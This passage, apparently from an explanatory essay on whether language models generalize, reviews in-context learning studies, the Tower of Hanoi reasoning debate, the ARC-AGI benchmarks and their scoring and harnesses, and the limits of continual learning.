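The network received up to 16 examples of *x* and *y* for a task and had to predict *y* each time. Each set of *w*'s defined a different task, so the researchers could choose exactly how many tasks to train the network on and then test it on new ones.

They compared the network with two ideal predictors. A recalling predictor assumes that the task must be one of those in training, and it works out which of them fit the examples best. A general predictor allows for any values of the *w*'s. A simpler case with only one *w* shows the difference. Suppose training contained only the rules *y* = 2*x* and *y* = 5*x*, and the new task is *y* = 3*x*. With the noise level from the study, the predictions for *x* = 4, where the right answer is 12, would be:

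| Examples given | Recalling predictor | General predictor |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1, *y* = 3 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| The same, plus *x* = 2, *y* = 6 | 8.0 | 11.4 |

The recalling predictor settles on *y* = 2*x*, the nearest rule it has stored, and more examples of this kind don't help. It has the same weakness as Chollet's imaginary table of video-game situations. The general predictor gets closer to 12 with each example.

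With up to about 64 training tasks, the real networks behaved like the recalling predictor, doing as well as possible on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards the general predictor, and there was a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Additional examples of the same tasks pushed the networks further towards recall below this threshold, but above it improved their performance on tasks that were not in their training data.

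The recalling predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so networks that generalized were doing slightly worse at what they were trained to do. One plausible reason they generalized anyway is that a network needs more capacity to store thousands of rules than to hold one method that works for all of them. The results fit this explanation, because larger networks needed more tasks before they generalized, and a common technique for keeping weights small reduced the number needed.

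Later studies support the finding and qualify it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorizing to generalizing in several settings, including one about drawing balls from urns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) adds that the variety of the tasks matters as well as their number. In that study each task was a point on a sphere, and the training tasks came from a cap around one pole. The networks could handle tasks near the opposite pole only once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre, enough to cover three-quarters of an ordinary sphere.

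Generalization may also be temporary. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes networks that first learn the general method, then drift back to memorizing as training continues. The paper hypothesizes that this reversal never happens above a second, higher level of variety.

All these networks were tiny, and each study kept to one narrow family of tasks, so a "new task" was only another rule of the same form. On Chollet's scale, this is close to local generalization. The experiments show that variety in the training tasks can shift a network from recall to learning, but we can't infer from them how far this has happened in a model trained on the web.

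### From Gato to GPT-6

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early attempt to extend the approach beyond text. Its developers turned words, pictures, button presses and robot arm movements into one kind of token sequence and trained a single network to predict the next token. With the same weights, Gato could chat, describe pictures, play Atari games and stack real blocks. It reached at least half of an expert's score on 450 of 604 control tasks. But it learned mostly from recordings of programs that each specialized in one task, so it had been prepared for nearly everything it did, and its breadth was mostly like that of MIRI's "Kludge AI".

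By 2026 the evidence of breadth was much stronger. FrontierMath consists mostly of unpublished problems, and those in Tier 4, its hardest part, can take a specialist weeks. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, said the tier could no longer distinguish between the best models.

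The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. But the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, leaving them out would have raised the first score only from 5 to about 9 per cent. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems.

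Mathematics suits this kind of training because answers are easy to check. The same model scored lower on OSWorld 2.0, the test of computer use, but that score is perhaps better evidence of breadth, since clicking through menus has little in common with number theory. A specialist system this good at research mathematics would normally be unable to use a computer desktop at all.

### The Bitter Lesson

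In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that methods relying on search or learning eventually overtake programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a subject, because they can make use of ever cheaper computing power. Building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then slows. The lesson is bitter because researchers usually find the losing method more satisfying to work on. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

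Language models look like another case. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but more than a hundred times as many weights, and it could do many things that GPT-2 could not. Linguists had spent decades writing grammars by hand, and hardly anything from those grammars went into either model.

The usual objection is that human knowledge still gets in by other routes. Rodney Brooks made it within days of the essay. He pointed out that people chose the structure of the networks behind the breakthrough in computer vision because an object remains the same object when it moves across a picture. Developers of language models make similar choices. They use the transformer, a design that lets the calculation for each token draw on any earlier token, and they decide which web pages to leave out, how much computer code to include and what to reward.

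Brooks is right that nobody starts from nothing, and the no-free-lunch theorem implies that nobody could. But these choices are different from the rules in an expert system. The transformer architecture contains no facts about infections or French verbs, and researchers have used it for pictures, proteins and Go as well as text. Sutton objected to building in what people have already found out, not to building in ways of learning. Rewards are harder to defend on these grounds, because somebody who has a model practise ten thousand algebra problems has decided that it should be good at algebra.

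Language models fit Sutton's argument least well in their training text, which is itself a record of what people have found out. Sutton has come to see this as a problem too, and has argued that systems which learn from their own experience will overtake those that imitate human writing. R&D World reports that he praised Marcus for having argued "again and again, for the limitations of LLMs" (large language models). The magazine presents this as a reversal, but Sutton's essay didn't discuss language models, and one can believe both that computation beats built-in knowledge and that human text is a form of built-in knowledge.

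### How much text a child needs

A child hears very roughly 10 million words a year, or 100 million by the age of ten. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words:

11,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 110,000

A child would need over a million years to hear as many words as Llama 3 was trained on. Chollet's definition of intelligence divides what a learner achieves by the information it needed, so this much training text counts heavily against the model.

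Comparing how many words a language model and a ten-year-old learn from is unfair to the model in one way, because no ten-year-old can write computer programs, summarize case law and converse in dozens of languages. A fairer comparison would look at a skill they share, such as grammar. In 2023 the BabyLM competition challenged researchers to train models on at most 100 million words. On its tests of grammar and simple language understanding, the best ones did better than some models trained on trillions of words. Grammar therefore doesn't seem to require trillions of words, although these small models understood far less about the world than a ten-year-old does.

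Children also get information through their other senses. Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At about 4 bytes per token, Llama 3's training text comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this measure the child has had twice as much data. But most of what the eyes send is nearly the same from one moment to the next, and the number of bytes doesn't measure how much a child learns. Blind children get no visual data, and they learn to speak and reason very well.

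Evolution also had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain before the child was born. This may well be the most important difference between the child and the model, and some people compare the first stage of a model's training to evolution rather than to childhood. The comparison is limited because the child can't have inherited nearly as much information as the model's training text contains. The whole human genome would fit into about 750 million bytes, a tiny fraction of the size of that text.

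Nobody can give a reliable ratio of the prior information that went into each learner, and 110,000 is certainly not that ratio. Researchers can directly test how much new material each learner now needs to learn an unfamiliar skill, and the learners' histories matter less for that question.

### Recall or reasoning?

High scores on old tests could come partly from recall. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple's Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse on AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better on the 2025 one. One explanation is that the training data included the older questions. Krakauer cites an earlier analysis of 591 language models by Ilić and Gignac, who thought the models' scores reflected achievement, like what pupils learn at school, and found little sign of the ability to reason about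 new problems.

Shojaee and colleagues therefore switched to four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each additional disk roughly doubles the work. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Simulators checked every move. The researchers mainly compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that answered directly, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

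On easy puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well or better. On medium ones the reasoning models were ahead, and on hard ones both kinds scored about zero. Three other findings attracted attention:

- As the puzzles approached the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write less, though they had plenty of room left.
- Giving a model the exact procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.
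- Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the last result occurred because larger River Crossing puzzles rarely appear on the web. They conclude that the models' reasoning does not generalize beyond a certain complexity.

Marcus welcomed the paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He wrote that Herbert Simon had solved the same puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, with AI in 1957, and that if a billion-dollar system could not solve it, its chances of reaching AGI were remote. He conceded that the argument was weakened by the fact that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers precisely to do such things reliably.

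### The replies

Lawsen (2025) found that the Apple team had wrongly marked models as failing when they did not solve impossible versions of River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three. Lawsen gives an AI model, Claude Opus, most of the credit for his short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The Apple team has since dropped those cases, but says its conclusion stands because most models already failed with three pairs.

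Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limit or stopped early to avoid it. One model had written that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. But by his own corrected estimate, the limit left enough room for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not a large disk placed on a small one. The output limit is therefore a poor explanation for most of these failures.

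His third argument is better. He asked models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. He ran only a few trials, but several models nearly always got it right, so they evidently had the method. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models' training data probably includes standard programs for these puzzles, so writing one would reveal little about how well a model reasons.

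In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they avoided the problem of long answers by asking for only a few moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is evidently a bad measure of how hard a puzzle is.

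Why did accuracy fall so suddenly? *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, complains that people who test models tend to overlook mundane explanations. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer one. They propose that small inaccuracies build up over a long repetitive task until they tip the model into a wrong token. For one setting of their formula, the chance of getting a task of length *c* entirely right is:

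*a* = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r* · *c*²))

where *r* describes how noisy the model is. If *r* is 0.0001, the model succeeds 98 per cent of the time when *c* is 50, 63 per cent when it is 100, 22 per cent when it is 200 and 6 per cent when it is 400. In the Tower of Hanoi that is a difference of only three disks. On a graph this looks like a collapse, but nothing has changed except the length of the task.

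They tested the formula on eight kinds of task with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most results well, but failed completely in one case until they changed the task. It also makes sense of Apple's finding that giving a model the procedure doesn't help, since a model that already has the method but makes mistakes carrying it out gains nothing from being told it again.

If language models fail at long tasks because they make occasional slips, checking each step should fix the problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that uses separate language model calls for each move, collects several answers, and accepts one once it leads the others by enough votes. The system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. However, people designed the division into steps and the voting, whereas we would expect someone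 with general intelligence to think of checking their own work.

Newer models can solve more complex puzzles than earlier ones. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. All the models solved the easiest versions of the Tower of Hanoi, and two still succeeded at the fourth level of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro was far ahead on a logic puzzle, but only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube, and no model solved the hardest puzzle about measuring water with jugs. A model that is best at one kind of puzzle and mediocre at another probably doesn't have one general method for solving puzzles.

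Utsho and colleagues go further and treat abrupt failure as a sign that a model isn't really reasoning, but their own mathematics undermines this. They note that if each step is right with probability *p*, a solution of *L* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᴸ, which falls steeply in the Tower of Hanoi however the model arrives at each step. Stronger models had also appeared by autumn 2026, so the points at which these six failed are weak evidence of the current limit.

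The puzzles debated in 2025 suggest that the models did more than recall answers but did not reason dependably, which is a narrower conclusion than either side wanted. The models could often state a general method, but they carried it out unreliably and rarely noticed their mistakes. They also seem to have done better on familiar puzzles.

### Can language models be enough?

LeCun expects the approach to stop short of human-level intelligence, and has started a company to pursue another one. He argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. He considers it hopeless to predict every pixel of a video, because too many details could turn out differently, so he wants systems that predict only the important features and use those predictions to plan. He has also argued that a system that produces one token after another must eventually go wrong. If each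 token has a chance *e* of being a fatal error, the chance of a correct answer of *n* tokens is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

The argument about tokens has not held up well. It assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected, but reasoning models sometimes correct their earlier errors, and Raju and Netrapalli found that a formula of this kind didn't fit their data. If the argument were right, success on long mathematical problems would also be very hard to explain. The argument about the physical world is much stronger, and FrontierMath doesn't test it.

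Marcus thinks the problem is that models struggle with anything outside their training, which he says he first wrote about in 1998. In a lecture that R&D World describes, he compared the laws relating computing power to performance with Moore's law, a trend in computer chips that held for decades and then ran out. He cited GPT-5 as a sign that the link between computing power and performance was weakening too. The results of 2026 are evidence against the idea that progress had nearly stopped, but they don't rule out that the models are missing something. Marcus would add separate parts that work in different ways, like those he believes make up the mind.

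In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) argue that more data can't solve the problem because the problem lies in the design of the networks. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, but nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this. They cite models that could solve competition problems but failed when two school problems were chained together. Yet the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, whose work they rely on, showed that systems of explicit symbols don't guarantee it either. If the lack of a guarantee ruled out general intelligence in networks, it would rule it out in symbolic systems too. A network can also learn to do what its design doesn't guarantee. Some of their evidence, such as the difficulty of the ARC puzzles, quickly became outdated.

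Those who expect the approach to succeed mostly argue from its record. Brockman says that speech, pictures and text look like very different applications but are all "kind of one model" with small adjustments. He also tells of a physicist who gave OpenAI's model a problem he had been working on for some time and had a solution 12 hours later. Brockman has an obvious interest in the claim, and an anecdote is weak evidence, but there is other evidence. Predicting text has produced models that understand pronouns, write working programs and solve unpublished mathematics problems, all of which were once standard examples of what it could never achieve. This record doesn't prove that the remaining problems are of the same kind. For example, more text may not solve the problem that a model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

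The two sides may also be describing different things. The leading systems of 2026 predict text, but they are also trained with rewards for solving problems, process images, and write and run ordinary programs for exact calculation. Marcus has long called for hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbols, and a language model that writes a program and reads the result is arguably one already. If such a system turned out to be generally intelligent, Brockman could say that language models had been enough, and Marcus could reply that they had needed these additions.

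## Tests on unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI series

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of flexibility because its solution is all over the internet. A better test would use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, since developers who know a task can build in the solution or have the system practise on thousands of similar tasks. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, for this purpose in 2019. He and Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize, which has added two harder versions. The three tests are now called ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Official scores come from tasks that ARC Prize keeps private.

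A new task can still be unfair if it depends on knowledge that only some test-takers have. ARC therefore relies only on the prior knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and space that Chollet thinks all people share. The spatial knowledge includes symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. The designers leave out words and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go".

### A small puzzle

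In the first two tests, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented example, in which all the shapes are on a black background:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | A red square of four cells, a blue line of two cells and a single green cell | Only the square, now green |
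| Example 2 | A blue L of five cells, a red line of three cells and a single yellow cell | Only the L, now yellow |
| Test | A red T of five cells, a green line of three cells and a single blue cell | ? |

The first example alone could mean that red shapes turn green or that only squares remain. The second example rules out both, because the red shape disappears and the remaining shape is an L. A rule that fits both examples is to keep the largest shape and give it the colour of the single cell, so the answer is a blue T.

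To find this rule, you have to see touching cells as one object and compare sizes, but you don't need to have learned anything at school. The next puzzle has a different rule. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. The test-taker gets two attempts and has to get every cell right.

### From 20 per cent to the ceiling

AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The first competition, in 2020, attracted 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and GPT-4o, the product of a much larger effort four years later, solved about 5 per cent.

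In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, at a cost of $27 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. With far more computing power, it scored 87.5 per cent. The average worker on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, solved 77 per cent of a public set of the puzzles. ARC Prize concluded that more computing power alone would not have got GPT-4 to this level.

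ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules involve more steps or depend on context. In a harder version of the invented puzzle, the rule might be to keep the largest shape if the single cell is in the top half of the grid, and otherwise to keep the smallest and turn it upside down. People take about 300 seconds for one of these puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one from the first test. The early language models that eWeek lists scored between 0 and 1.3 per cent.

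Both tests then fell quickly. Most of the later figures below come from Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of attempts to solve the puzzles:

| Test | Model | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, with the most computing power | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,500 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
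| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | March 2025 | 1.3% | $0.004 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |

The fall in cost is less impressive than it looks. The o3 system made a great many attempts at each puzzle in parallel, and Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the saving to later systems making fewer attempts.

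GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to November. By November, ten models in the table had all scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, so that test could no longer separate them. ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-2 as fully solvable by people, meaning that a panel of people can solve every puzzle between them, but the average individual scored 60 per cent. The best models had passed that average some time before November.

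### Where the gains came from

Long reasoning made the first big difference because it lets a model propose a rule, test it on the examples and try another if it fails. A model that has to answer straight away can't check its first idea this way. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that even the latest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they had to answer without reasoning.

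Developers can also build the checking into the software around the model. The model writes a short program, such as "keep the red shape and paint it green", and the software runs it on the examples. If the result is wrong, the software returns the error to the model, which revises the program. This works well for ARC because the examples in each puzzle include the correct outputs, so the software can check each program against them. The company Poetiq scored 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 per puzzle.

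Searching for programs can solve some puzzles even without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles this way, for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

The third source of gains, practice on similar puzzles, poses the biggest problem for the test. NVARC, the winning team in the 2025 competition, generated hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million weights, trained solely on ARC data. It solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, roughly as many as the average Mechanical Turk worker, and about 17 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The network can't do anything outside ARC, so scoring 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1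 evidently doesn't require general intelligence.

The leading language models had probably also been trained on similar puzzles. Models receive ARC grids as numbers, and in ARC's convention 3 means green and 6 means magenta. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". This suggests that the model's training data included a lot of ARC data, though not necessarily the private puzzles. ARC Prize believes that companies, intentionally or not, trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the private ones were no longer really unfamiliar.

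Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the progress came from practice and how much from better reasoning, though Claude Opus 4.6's scores give some idea. It scored 93 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026 and has a different format.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for the player, so fast reactions don't help. ARC Prize means the games to test four abilities:

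- Exploration: trying things to find out how the game works.
- Modelling: working out rules that predict what an action will do.
- Goal-setting: inferring what counts as winning.
- Planning: finding a series of actions that leads there, and changing it if something unexpected happens.

The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Suppose pressing a key in the first level moves a blue block, and the level ends when the block reaches a grey square. The second level might add a wall that disappears when the block touches something orange. A player who has understood the first level only has to work out how the wall behaves.

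An in-house studio built 135 of these games. Only 25 are public, and ARC Prize deliberately made the private ones harder and different. To check that two games were distinct, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. They also rejected levels that random play could solve too often, although it can still sometimes win the easy first levels.

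ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but a game qualified if as few as two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level. Many games had six or more successes. A typical attempt took about seven minutes.

### How ARC Prize scores a game

The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting the game. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by the number of actions they took and uses the middle person as the baseline. If the baseline is *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the level score, as *VISTA* (2026) restates it from the official scoring program, is:

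*S* = min( 1.15, (*h* / *a*)² )

Suppose *h* is 20. An AI that also takes 20 actions scores 1, one that takes 25 scores (20/25)² = 0.64, and one that takes 40 scores 0.25. An AI that finds a shortcut and needs only 10 would score 4, but the cap limits it to 1.15. (ARC Prize's paper prints the cap inside the square, which would allow 1.32, but its explanation gives 1.15 as the maximum.) A level that the AI doesn't finish scores 0, and ARC Prize stops the AI after five times the human number of actions.

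Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40 per cent. Doing better than people on some levels can make up for doing worse on others, but no game's score can exceed 100 per cent.

An AI could therefore score 63 per cent by finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than people, or by matching people in some games and making no progress in others, so a score is not the share of games solved.

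### From half a per cent to 100

The best model at launch did hardly anything. Finishing only the first level of a five-level game, as efficiently as people, is worth 6.7 per cent, so an average of 0.5 per cent is like doing that in one game out of 13. The scores then rose within months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
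| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% |

The March figure follows a scoring rule that ARC Prize revised in April. Under the original rule, the best score was 0.37 per cent.

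TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to reach 100 per cent and reports user complaints about its faults. ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness used for the November scores. It lists GPT-6 Astra at 99.95 per cent, which matches the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores may also come from that kind of harness and shouldn't be compared with the 62.7 per cent.

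### Why the harness matters so much

Astra's two scores came from the same model on the same day, so the difference between them isn't progress. The scores came from different harnesses, which are the software around the model, and these differ in what they preserve from one action to the next. A reasoning model may write several pages of working before it takes an action. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state, in a form outsiders can't read, and compresses the history when it gets too long.

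Suppose a wall disappears and the model generates three possible explanations. It records only the most likely one and continues. If that explanation turns out to be wrong, a model that no longer has its earlier reasoning may have to generate the other two again and repeat some experiments. Repeating them takes extra actions, and taking twice as many actions cuts the score for that level to a quarter.

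The results fit this explanation. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6 per cent at its medium reasoning setting and 62.7 at its highest. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 98.4 at every setting from medium upwards. The better run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

At launch, ARC Prize kept results from purpose-built harnesses off its official leaderboard. It still valued research on them and set up a separate community leaderboard for their scores. It had already worked with researchers at Duke University, who built a harness using a few of the public games. This harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The harness evidently contained strategies that suited only some games, and ARC Prize didn't want its official scores to measure the intelligence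 of the people who wrote it.

The situation changed after July, when OpenAI complained about GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed the effect of retaining the model's reasoning and compressing its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3 per cent, compared with an official score of 7.8 per cent. That would be nearly a fivefold increase, so the tripling in OpenAI's title must refer to a different starting score.

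Chollet replied that harnesses containing knowledge about the test were off limits, but general settings available to every customer were fair. He conceded that companies might then use different settings, but thought this was acceptable if they reported the settings and the cost.

This seems right, because people playing the games also remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. The 99.9 per cent score is therefore the better measure of what Astra can do, but the 62.7 per cent score is more useful for comparing it with other models under the same restrictions.

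### The case that Astra learned efficiently

ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. This figure must refer to the second harness, because a run that efficient would score above 90 per cent. The comparison is demanding because the median excludes anyone who failed to finish the level.

AlphaZero needed 44 million practice games to master chess, whereas Astra had to work out the rules and aim of each private game while playing it for the first time. According to ARC Prize, it represented the games as logical rules and created a shorthand to keep track of them. Within this type of game, this is roughly the efficient learning that Chollet's definition requires. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only recall their training data.

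But counting actions leaves out the effort between them. A model can write any amount before each move without lowering its score. Astra's run on 55 private games cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 to $16 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it. The comparison is crude, and prices will probably fall, but Astra would rate much lower under a definition that counts computing power, such as Wang's.

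### Was the test still unfamiliar?

Chollet's measure also takes into account what the learner knew beforehand. Companies could study the format from the preview games of July 2025 and the 25 public games of March 2026, then train their models on large numbers of imitations. ARC Prize says it will discount scores from systems specially prepared for the test, but it tests the models over the internet and can't inspect their training.

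The evidence that this happened is suggestive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test can't show what Anthropic used. The test also concerns Opus 5, which was far behind Astra, and ARC Prize credits Opus 5's success to better reasoning.

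Practice of this kind wouldn't make the result worthless, since a person who has played hundreds of puzzle games also learns a new one faster, and is really learning it. But we couldn't conclude that the same person would quickly learn a very different task, such as running a hospital.

The games are also much simpler than most real situations. Nothing changes until the player acts, the same actions lead to the same results, and there are only a few keys to try. Each level has a solution, and the player can tell when they have found it. ARC Prize argues in its own paper that reasoning models do best where they have enough background knowledge and exact feedback on whether they succeeded, and its games provide that feedback. Even "goal-setting" in these games means discovering an aim that a designer has hidden, which is easier to check than deciding what is worth doing.

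### What a full score can't show

In April 2026, when the best models were still below 1 per cent, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* stated, "We do not yet have AGI", citing its human results as the evidence. When Astra closed that gap in September, ARC Prize still didn't claim that AGI had arrived. These positions are consistent, because a machine that can't learn something people learn easily lacks an ability they have, but one that can learn it may still lack others. Chollet had made the same point about o3 in 2024, when he wrote that passing ARC-AGI does not amount to achieving AGI.

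A high score on one ARC test has also been a poor guide to performance on the next. Like Opus 4.6, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, showed this pattern. In November 2026 it scored 96.5 per cent on the first test, 81.7 on the second and 2.55 on the third.

The best evidence would therefore come from a test in a new format, given before companies have had time to prepare. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), ARC Prize plans a new version every year up to the fifth. Case and Danger describe the subject of ARC-AGI-4 as open-ended innovation, but ARC Prize's table had no results for it in late November 2026. If the leading models did well on their first attempt, that would greatly strengthen the claim that they can learn new kinds of task efficiently. A bad first result would be harder to interpret, because the software around the model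 might again be discarding something the model needed.

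## What current systems still do poorly: lasting memory, continual learning and reliability

GPT-6 Astra lost whatever it had worked out about an ARC game when the run ended. To play the same game a week later, it would have to relearn what the keys do, unless somebody had saved its notes. A person who had solved the game would probably still remember most of it.

A language model can hold information in its weights or in its input. The weights store what it learned in training, and developers normally freeze them before release. The input contains the current conversation, any documents the user has added and the model's own working. What a model learns from its input, called in-context learning, lasts only as long as the text stays there. When the session ends, the software discards the text or, at best, saves a summary.

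A model that worked in an office job for a month would start the last day with the same weights it had on the first. A person new to the same job has to ask on her first day how the firm formats its invoices. By the end of the month she no longer asks, she can guess which customers will pay late, and she does the routine work much faster, although she has written down very little of this.

The software could give the model a record of the whole month to read. At 10,000 words an hour, however, 160 working hours come to 1.6 million words, or more than two million tokens, and several leading models accept only about one million. Long inputs also require a lot of computation. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so an input of *n* tokens requires about *n*²/2 comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples that number. Hendrycks and colleagues add that very long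 inputs can overload a model's attention, and that this approach fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model after release, but companies have practical reasons to avoid this. Separate weights for every customer would be expensive, while shared weights might reveal one customer's secrets to another. Safety tests done before release would also no longer cover the model in use. Even without these problems, new training can destroy what the model learned earlier.

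### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose a tiny model with two weights predicts the price of a cinema ticket:

price = *w*₁ · (number of tickets) + *w*₂ · (number of vouchers)

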